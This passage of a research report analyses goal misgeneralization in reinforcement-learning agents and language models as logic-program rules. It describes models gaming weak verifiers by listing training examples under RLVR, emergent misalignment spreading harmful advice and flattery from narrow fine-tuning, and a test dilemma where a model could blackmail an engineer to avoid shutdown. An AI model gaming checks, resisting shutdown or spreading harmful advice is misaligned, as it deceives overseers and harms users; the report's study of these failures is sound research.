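Listing the candidate features is harder. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. If the designers never think of the wall at the end of the level as a candidate feature, they will not measure how simple it is.

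*Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need such a list. One network assigns labels to a set of inputs, and the network under study trains on about 30 of them. The first network then adjusts its labels until the second can predict the rest accurately. This produces a function that the second network generalizes easily, and repeating the process with a penalty for overlap produces more. The method recovered the known biases of simple statistical learners, but someone would still have to work out whether a function it found on game screens corresponded to "coin", "right end" or something else.

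## Goal misgeneralization cases written as rules

Designers usually find out which rule an agent has adopted by putting it in a situation where the consistent rules disagree. Langosco and colleagues did this in four games, and Shah and colleagues in a more varied set of tasks. For each case, they described the intended goal and the one the agent seemed to pursue. Writing the two goals as clauses shows how they are related in the generality ordering.

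### Four games

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' games saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on about 100,000 randomly generated levels.

To test whether the CoinRun agent that ran past the displaced coin was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The network's second output, the *critic*, estimated how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The network had therefore learned one unintended rule for acting and another for estimating reward.

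The coin had at most a small influence on the agent's route. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed a displaced coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

Two of the other games take place in mazes. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In the other, the goal is a yellow diagonal line at a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. (This leaves out trials in which it had to cross the line to get there.)

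In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

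Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built simpler versions of these games. The cheese is usually in a corner in their first maze and on a dish in their second. Their version of Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Standard training again produced agents that competently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys, even when the two goals called for different behavior in a small share of the training levels.

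These agents received a grid of yes/no values instead of pixels, so they did not have to learn what cheese looks like in a picture. They still adopted "corner", which means the difficulty of recognizing an object can't be the whole reason agents learn a location instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define a level as giving the agent no reason to abandon the unintended goal when every best policy for that goal is also a best policy for the true one. Suppose the cheese lies on the only route to the corner. The clauses for "cheese" and "corner" then pick out different places, but a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese anyway. An agent can therefore follow the wrong rule without losing reward, even on a level where the two rules pick out different places.

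### Shields, trees, questions and partners

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, which disappears along with the monster. One group of agents trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so missed apples. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps largely ignored the shields once the monsters were gone.

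In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that the grid usually stayed full, and chopping faster always earned more points. As it became more skilful, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained.

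A third task involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before the answer.

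Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following its partner, although it lost points for each wrong sphere and could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

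Their last case may not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers to such questions, the model learned what their feedback rewarded and did not misgeneralize.

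### Sorting the cases

Neither group of researchers wrote these goals as clauses or compared their generality. The translations and the sorting in the table are this report's interpretation. The head of each clause names something the agent does, and the body gives the conditions for doing it.

| Case | Intended rule | Learned rule | Change | Learned rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | `take(X) :- key(X), chest_waiting.` | `take(X) :- key(X).` | condition dropped | more general |
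| Monster Gridworld | `take(X) :- shield(X), monster_left.` | `take(X) :- shield(X).` | condition dropped | more general |
| Tree Gridworld | `chop(X) :- tree(X), many_trees.` | `chop(X) :- tree(X).` | condition dropped | more general |
| InstructGPT (doubtful) | `answer(X) :- harmless(X).` | `answer(X).` | condition dropped | more general |
| Gopher's sums | `answer(X) :- all_known(X).` | `answer(X) :- all_known(X), asked_once(X).` | condition added | more specific |
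| CoinRun | `reach(X) :- coin(X).` | `reach(X) :- right_end(X).` | feature swapped | incomparable |
| Maze with cheese | `reach(X) :- cheese(X).` | `reach(X) :- corner(X).` | feature swapped | incomparable |
| Maze with a yellow line | `reach(X) :- line(X).` | `reach(X) :- yellow(X).` | feature swapped | incomparable |
| Wrong partner | `visit(X) :- next_in_order(X).` | `visit(X) :- partner_visits(X).` | feature swapped | incomparable |

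The number of cases in each group is weak evidence of how common each change is, because Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. According to a forum reply, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, only the partner and InstructGPT cases needed no coaxing.

### Cases with two translations

Several of these cases could go in a different row. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes one possible CoinRun goal as picking up the coin and going to the end of the level. If the designers had wanted that, the agent would have dropped a condition. They only wanted the coin, so `reach(X) :- coin(X)` is the better translation. But we can also describe the agent by the buttons it presses, with S for the situation on the screen:

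```
intended:  press_right(S) :- coin_to_the_right(S).
learned:   press_right(S).
```

The permeable wall gives some support to this description, because the agent kept moving right when there was nothing left to reach. The agent's rule therefore swaps one feature for another when we write it in terms of the places the agent reaches, but drops a condition when we write it in terms of the buttons the agent presses.

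The partner case is similar. A sensible policy would be to follow a partner that knows the order, but the agent dropped the condition that the partner knows the order. In the maze with the yellow line, a designer who wanted only yellow lines would say that the agent had dropped `line(X)`. Langosco and colleagues call this case goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems.

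Whether Gopher's rule is too general or too specific depends on which of two actions we put in the head. At each turn, Gopher either asks a question or answers. It answers in fewer situations than intended and therefore asks in more, so its rule for answering is too specific and its rule for asking is too general.

If an agent always chooses exactly one option, no complete policy can be more general than another. Suppose policies A and B each choose one option in every situation, and B makes every choice that A makes. Then B can't make any other choices, so the two policies are the same. We can compare policies by generality only if we pick one action and look at when each policy takes it.

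Shah and colleagues illustrate this kind of choice with an assistant that learns from how Alice books flights. In both of Alice's recorded bookings, she chose the only flight without a stop, and it happened to leave at night. The assistant gives weights to cost, stops and night departures. Weights of (−1, −5, −3) fit both bookings and match Alice's real preferences for cheap, direct, daytime flights. Weights of (1, −5, 2) also fit, but they make the assistant look for expensive flights that leave at night. Neither set of weights is more general than the other, and the two don't differ by an added or dropped condition.

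The description matters less in the three games with dropped conditions. If we wrote a rule for leaving a tree alone instead of chopping it, the learned rule would become more specific, but it would still be shorter, because "never leave a tree" needs no condition about how many trees remain.

### Dropped conditions and the direction of search

A general-to-specific search keeps a condition only if it excludes some negative example. The three games fit this well, because the conditions that the agents dropped would have excluded very few training examples. In training, nearly every key had a chest to open, monsters were almost always present, and the grid was usually full of trees.

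An lgg learner would have kept all three conditions, because nearly all the useful keys, shields and trees in training met them. It would have behaved as the designers intended in all three games.

Tree Gridworld also shows an agent adding a missing condition. The agent at first chopped every tree it could reach, and began to spare trees only after it had chopped almost all of them and its rewards had dwindled. A top-down search would also add a condition, since it makes a rule more specific once the rule covers negative examples.

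The fit is less exact in Monster Gridworld. Shah and colleagues point out that the training games contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. The rule "take every shield" was only nearly as good as the intended one, so it was not strictly consistent. The agents also followed that rule only partly, which no clause can express. They collected more shields than agents trained on long games, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples.

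*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists a further rule that might have worked in training: collect exactly five shields, then apples. The paper conjectures that agents adopt simpler goals because these fix fewer of the network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce them, but it does not test this on any agent. The conjecture resembles the earlier argument about functions that random weights produce often.

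A more serious problem with using these cases as evidence against the lgg is that a collection of goal misgeneralization cases will contain few of the lgg's typical mistakes, even if networks often make them. A network that had kept all the shared conditions in the three games would have done what its designers wanted, and nobody would have reported a failure. In CoinRun, a network that required both features would have found no place that had both when the coin was in the middle, and might have wandered about or stood still. Both definitions of goal misgeneralization exclude such an agent because it no longer seems to pursue any goal. The cases therefore show that these networks dropped conditions an lgg learner would have kept, but not that networks generally do.

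Gopher's behaviour lies between that of the two kinds of learner. In all ten examples, the computer answered after exactly two questions, so their lgg would require exactly two. Gopher answered after one question if there was one unknown, and after three if there were three, so it kept only the weaker requirement of at least one question. This requirement contradicted the prompt's explicit instruction that the computer gives the answer once it knows all the values.

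### A tie between two colours

The ordering does not predict which of two incomparable rules a network will adopt. If nothing else favours either rule, the tie prediction is that the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, should affect which one the network adopts.

In CoinRun, "right end", or "move right", was probably easier for the networks to learn than "coin". Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained with different seeds. If the two rules were equally easy, we would expect some agents to go for the coin. The experiment did not measure ease of learning separately.

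The maze with the yellow line allows a better test. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and tested them in over 10 million games. They first found a flaw in the original game, which shrinks each image before the agent sees it. This made the line disappear completely in about half of the levels they sampled, while the gem disappeared in only 20%. The agent's 89% preference for the gem is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

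The researchers trained 100 agents, differing only in their seeds, in small mazes where both objects were always visible. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how a computer stores colour. An image consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by using either channel alone. On a black background, the two kinds of agent would then see different things:

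| Channel used | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | both objects | only the gem | only the red line |
| green | only the gem | both objects | only the green line |

An agent that sees both objects can choose the line because of its shape. An agent that sees only the gem goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. The two learned rules would be

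```
reach(X) :- line(X), bright_in_red(X).
reach(X) :- line(X), bright_in_green(X).
```

but when no bright line is visible, the agent settles for whatever is bright in its channel. The clauses are incomparable and have the same length. If we swap "red" and "green", the training task stays the same on a black background, apart from the colours of the walls and the mouse.

When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between the red line and the green line, which matches the tie prediction. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the table implies. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, so the choice of channel explains much of the variation, but not all of it.

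On the original textured backgrounds, agents had chosen the gem over the red line more consistently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the textures were unevenly spread over the three channels, which would make the goal easier to find in one channel than in another. If so, the textures, though unrelated to the goal, broke the tie by changing how available each feature was.

Two details complicate the comparison with ILP. In these experiments, the seed determines the training mazes as well as the network's starting weights, so changing the seed also changes the data slightly. And many agents had no strong preference between the red and green lines, which suggests that they used both channels, whereas a search for the shortest clause would have picked one.

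The researchers trained another 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where it is visible only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel. Instead, about half pursued the gem, and this remains unexplained. They may have learned a rule that requires the goal to be bright in red and dark in green, which would also fit the training mazes and would choose the gem, but this is only a guess.

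Some rules were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test of only a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

### Agents with more than one goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment with several possible goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of these goals, and the researchers often found the choice "inexplicable". The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues on a given occasion.

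No single clause describes such an agent, but a program with several clauses might. Suppose a CoinRun agent went for the coin on dark backgrounds and for the right end on light ones:

```
reach(X) :- coin(X), dark_background.
reach(X) :- right_end(X), light_background.
```

In the diamond of coin rules, this program lies between "both" and "either" and is incomparable with "coin" and "right end". It is also consistent with all the standard levels. Every irrelevant feature that varies between levels allows more programs like this, and to a researcher who ignores the background, the agent would seem to change its goal for no reason. If the choice is truly random, no set of clauses predicts it.

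Brown and Young describe mixtures with numbers instead. In tests of their 298 maze agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow line. Both groups used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so a general preference for one kind of feature can't explain both results.

In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises its total value to a fixed target, say 1. In the simplest version, the goal's features share the increase in proportion to the square of their *salience*, a measure of how quickly the agent comes to value each one. If shape is twice as salient as colour, an agent that starts with all feature values at zero and trains on a red cross ends up valuing crosses at 0.8 and red at 0.2. It would then prefer a blue cross to a red ring.

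The model also shows how earlier training affects later goals. Suppose that colour and shape are equally salient and an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| Stage | red | cross | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on a red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training needs to add only another 0.5, and half of that goes to red. The agent therefore values rings less than crosses, although it trained on rings last. If the stages were reversed, it would value rings more than crosses.

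The lgg of the two goals is `reach(X) :- red(X)`, and red does end up with the highest value. But the agent's preference between a blue cross and a blue ring depends on which goal comes first, even though the lgg is the same in either order. A generality ordering can't predict that difference, because it compares rules without regard to the order of the examples.

Brown and Young's agents showed these effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a repeated feature became stronger and limited the value of the new feature beside it. But training order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted their choices almost as well.

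### Language-model agents

Useless keys can also distract language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key.

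In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. We would expect about 50% if it had no preference between the routes.

As in Keys and Chests, the model seems to have dropped the condition that a key must have a use, though it follows the more general rule only some of the time. The comparison is limited because the model had no training levels for this task. Its tendency to seek keys presumably comes from its earlier training, and we can't check which rules were consistent with that training.

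In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a clear example of an added condition. They taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. The A and B questions differ only in their label. After this first stage, the model played each character about half the time.

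The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

```
intended:  answer(Q) :- question(Q).
learned:   answer(Q) :- question(Q), label_a(Q).
```

The learned rule is more specific than the intended one and, like an lgg, contains a condition that every rewarded example shared. But the first stage had already taught the model two characters, neither of which answers everything. The rewards selected the better one, so the model did not arrive at the rule by comparing examples. In ILP terms, the earlier training acted somewhat like a language bias that excluded the intended rule.

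Barzdukas and colleagues used the same method to build a model that treats tasks from different years differently. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 did not help with those from 2027. Each round of training removed only the false restriction for the year it covered.

They also prove a result about ties. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies, and policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ. The probabilities depend on adjustable scores ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(ηᵢ). Gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes each score at the rate

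```
wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)
```

If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, the gap between their scores changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄). This rate is positive if policy 1 starts out more probable and the mixture still contains some worse policy. Training therefore increases the ratio of policy 1's probability to policy 2's, even though both earn the same reward.

In CoinRun, this would mean that a small initial lean towards "right end" grows during training on levels where both rules earn the same reward. The proof assumes that the policies themselves stay fixed, which is not true of a network learning the game from scratch. The assumption fits language models better, because they can already produce many kinds of behaviour before anyone rewards them.

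## Language models: listed examples, narrow rules and broad rules

Language models can attempt ILP tasks directly, because a prompt can hold the background knowledge and the examples, and the answer can be a logic program. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave more than a dozen models tasks about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a minimal rule that separates the two groups. Their simplest illustration has one train of each kind. A model could answer it in at least two ways:

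```
background:  car_color(car0,red).    car_color(car1,blue).
             has_car(train0,car0).   has_car(train1,car1).
examples:    eastbound(train0).      westbound(train1).

rule:        eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
list:        eastbound(train0).
```

Both answers entail every positive example and no negative one, which is all the standard ILP task requires. The list is the least general theory that does so. It covers only the eastbound trains in the prompt, so a new train with a red car would count as westbound.

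ILP systems can make the same mistake, as the breadth-first search did when it was allowed to use constants and returned `reach(a)`. In the two-train example, a preference for short programs favours the list, which has one literal while the rule has three. With ten eastbound trains, the list would have ten literals and the rule would still have three, so the same preference would favour the rule. ILP designers can rule out lists by setting the language bias to exclude the names of particular objects. Helff and colleagues asked for the underlying pattern in their prompts, but a checker that only runs the answer on the examples doesn't enforce that request.

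Some models wrote the list openly. GPT-5 mini answered one task with ten facts, from `eastbound(train0)` to `eastbound(train9)`. On another task, GPT-5 wrote something that looks more like a rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ... ; has_car(T,car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or". Each condition names one particular car, so the clause is still a list of the trains in the prompt.

### Renaming the trains

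Helff and colleagues detect such answers by running every answer on two versions of the task. The first is the original. In the second, every train and car has a new name, so `train0` might become `t1` and `car0` might become `c1`, but each train keeps its cars and direction, and the colours and other attributes keep their names. An answer that passes on the original task but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

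The red-car rule passes both checks because it contains no names of trains or cars. Any T and C that satisfy its conditions in the original task also satisfy them under their new names. The fact `eastbound(train0)` fails the second check because the renamed task has no `train0`. Researchers need only the model's answer to run the test, so they can apply it to commercial models whose internals they can't inspect.

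However, the test detects only whether a model has memorized the examples, not which of several general rules the designers wanted. Suppose every eastbound train in a task had a car that was both red and short, and no westbound train had a red car or a short one. "Has a short car" would then pass both checks, just as "has a red car" does. Likewise, if the places in the levels were renamed, all four coin rules would still pass and only `reach(a)` would fail.

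### Which models gave lists

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows some of the results. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that passed.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hardest tasks solved | Shortcuts on hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
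|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 | 0 |

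Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in difficulty levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. Nearly three quarters of them came from GPT-5 nano. None came from the eight models trained without RLVR, though this is presumed for the OpenAI models among them.

Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing the examples when finding a rule becomes too difficult. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because several models failed almost all of the hardest tasks without giving any lists. GPT-5 mini also gave more lists when it had more computing time, even though it solved more tasks. At low effort, it failed 92% of the hardest tasks but never answered with a list.

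The comparison between models leaves some doubt about RLVR's role too. OpenAI doesn't publish enough for outsiders to be sure how it trained each model. Olmo-3 32B produced no shortcuts despite its RLVR training, although Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. All the tasks also came from one benchmark about trains.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, for about 500 steps on the train tasks. They rewarded one copy for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with new names, with a maximum reward of 10. They scored both copies by both checks throughout, so any difference between a copy's two scores would show how much it relied on names.

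In the copy rewarded by the weaker check, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original tasks kept rising while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used the same model, tasks and training procedure, so the difference in reward must have caused the gap.

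### A habit that works on every task

Within one task, a language model trained with RLVR produces a rule about trains, and a list of the positive examples is the most specific rule available. Over many tasks, the model also learns a policy for answering, such as "list the positive examples". This policy is very general, because the weak checker accepts it on any train task, whatever the intended rule is. The lists therefore don't show that RLVR makes language models prefer specific rules.

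This may help explain why another experiment with a weak checker found no increase in unwanted answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to solve 250 beginner-level programming problems. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, which let through some wrong programs. Others were rewarded for passing about a hundred additional tests per problem instead.

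After 400 steps, the copies with the stricter tests were only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new problems. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones was at its long-run level from the start of training. It did not grow in two other models of similar size either, and in one of them it declined. The models were already writing the same wrong programs before training.

In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned a reward only on the problem whose tests it happened to pass, so repeating it on the next problem would earn nothing. Listing the trains, by contrast, earns a reward on every task, so each success can reinforce a policy the model can reuse. Neither Zhang nor Helff and colleagues tested this explanation, and their experiments also differed in model size, task type and training length. In Helff and colleagues' run, no gap had appeared by step 200 either.

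### Bad medical advice, or bad advice in general

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Suppose the examples are medical questions with harmful answers. The model could learn to give harmful answers to medical questions, or to any question:

```
narrow:  harm(Q) :- medical(Q).
broad:   harm(Q).
```

Here `harm(Q)` means that the model answers question Q harmfully. Unlike "coin" and "right end", these two rules are comparable, so we can use the ordering to predict which one the learner adopts once we know how it searches. An lgg learner would keep the condition `medical(Q)`, because every example meets it. A learner that looks for the shortest rule would drop it, because the fine-tuning data contain no harmless answers to other questions.

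Muggleton's score for positive examples can also be used to predict which rule the learner adopts. If 5% of all questions are medical and the learner assumes that its examples are drawn from the questions its target rule covers, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 20, and ten examples multiply them by about ten trillion. The learner would almost certainly adopt the narrow rule unless it had considered that rule extremely improbable beforehand.

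Language models often follow something closer to the broad rule. In *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow set of fine-tuning examples to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

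Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. What spread seems to depend on why the code was insecure. In logic programming terms, the models apparently had something like a predicate for harmful intent, which the educational examples did not satisfy.

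Work from late 2025 on *weird generalization* extends the finding. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data can turn into broader behaviour. The behaviour need not be harmful. For example, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when its instructions gave it a nerdy character, and the chatbot then brought up goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

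### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that training finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found the broad one much easier to reach. If stability here means that small changes to the weights barely worsen performance, this resembles the prediction from singular learning theory that training favours solutions with a wide region of nearby weights that do almost as well.

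Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of weight adjustments at each stage of training. Some schedules repeatedly returned to large adjustments, which might have moved the model out of a broad solution and into a narrow one. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run fitted the training examples better than the other, yet also behaved better on other questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they used more test questions.

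In most of their experiments, models that fitted the harmful examples more closely also behaved worse elsewhere. This makes data sets hard to compare, since one may seem to produce a broader rule than another only because the model learned its examples more thoroughly.

Part of the spread may have a cause other than a rule about harm. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and made two training sets, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Neither version of `harm(Q)` fits the upvoted answers. A more likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, including its safety training.

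### What counts as misaligned

The broad rule is also less uniform than `harm(Q)` suggests. Researchers often measure misalignment by having a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual thresholds, which count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense, but the method still combines many kinds of behaviour into a single rate.

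Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Suppose one model has learned to deceive people and another to give dangerous advice. The two models may answer the same number of test questions badly, but neither rule is more general than the other. An overall rate measures something like the size of a rule's coverage, which isn't enough to place the rule in the generality ordering.

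Incidental features of the examples matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A designer who had not considered answer length as a possible condition could easily have mistaken the first result for a cure.

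### Measuring the spread

A model rarely follows either rule completely, so in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models misbehaved in the training domain and in others. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and tested them on other subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and do-it-yourself repairs. They separately trained models to flatter users excessively when answering legal or medical questions.

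The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

```
Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)
```

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly misbehaviour elsewhere rises with misbehaviour in the training domain. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of repair questions. If its rate on medical questions were 84%, its rate on repair questions would be 31%, and if the medical rate were 97.7%, the repair rate would be 50%.

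For comparison, a model that followed the broad rule with some fixed probability would misbehave equally often everywhere, so α would be 0 and β would be 1. If it followed the narrow rule, its rate of misbehavior elsewhere would not rise, so β would be 0.

For unsafe advice, most slopes lay between these extremes. For example, when the researchers trained the models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, four of the five had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66, and the fifth had 0.16. The models trained to flatter users did so about as often on new subjects as on the one in the training examples.

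This is difficult to explain by generality alone. The candidate rules for flattery have the same form as those for harm:

```
narrow:  flatter(Q) :- legal(Q).
broad:   flatter(Q).
```

In both cases the broad rule lacks one condition that the narrow rule has, so the ordering alone gives the same prediction for both. But flattery spread almost completely and unsafe advice only partly.

Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the slope without changing the examples or the rules consistent with them. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In 48 of 50 comparisons, the slope was lower when they trained only the last three layers on unsafe advice than when they trained only the first three. One model's slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 when they trained the first three layers, 0.82 when they trained all of them and 0.69 when they trained the last three.

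Penalizing large weights and limiting how complex the changes to the weights can be, two standard ways of restraining training, had much less effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13, whereas training only the last three layers typically lowered it by 0.28. If the model adopted the broad rule merely because it was simpler, we might expect restrictions on complexity to matter more. However, these methods may not restrict the kind of complexity that distinguishes the two rules.

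The line has some practical value because it roughly fits different models. Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's rates. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. But each pair of subjects needs its own fitted line, so the method extrapolates from earlier measurements and doesn't derive the spread from the rules.

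### Good behaviour that stays where it was taught

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to behave well in a few kinds of situation is often not enough to make it behave well in others. This suggests that broad rules are not always easier to learn. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with two of its older models, and tested them in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working on its own learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it could blackmail the engineer to prevent this.

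The most direct remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in which a model had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. This training reduced the rate of misaligned actions in the test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

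Broader automated audits of the model's behaviour did not show a matching improvement. With A for an action open to the model, the results look more like the narrow rule than the broad one:

```
narrow:  refuse(A) :- unethical(A), own_goal_at_stake(A).
broad:   refuse(A) :- unethical(A).
```

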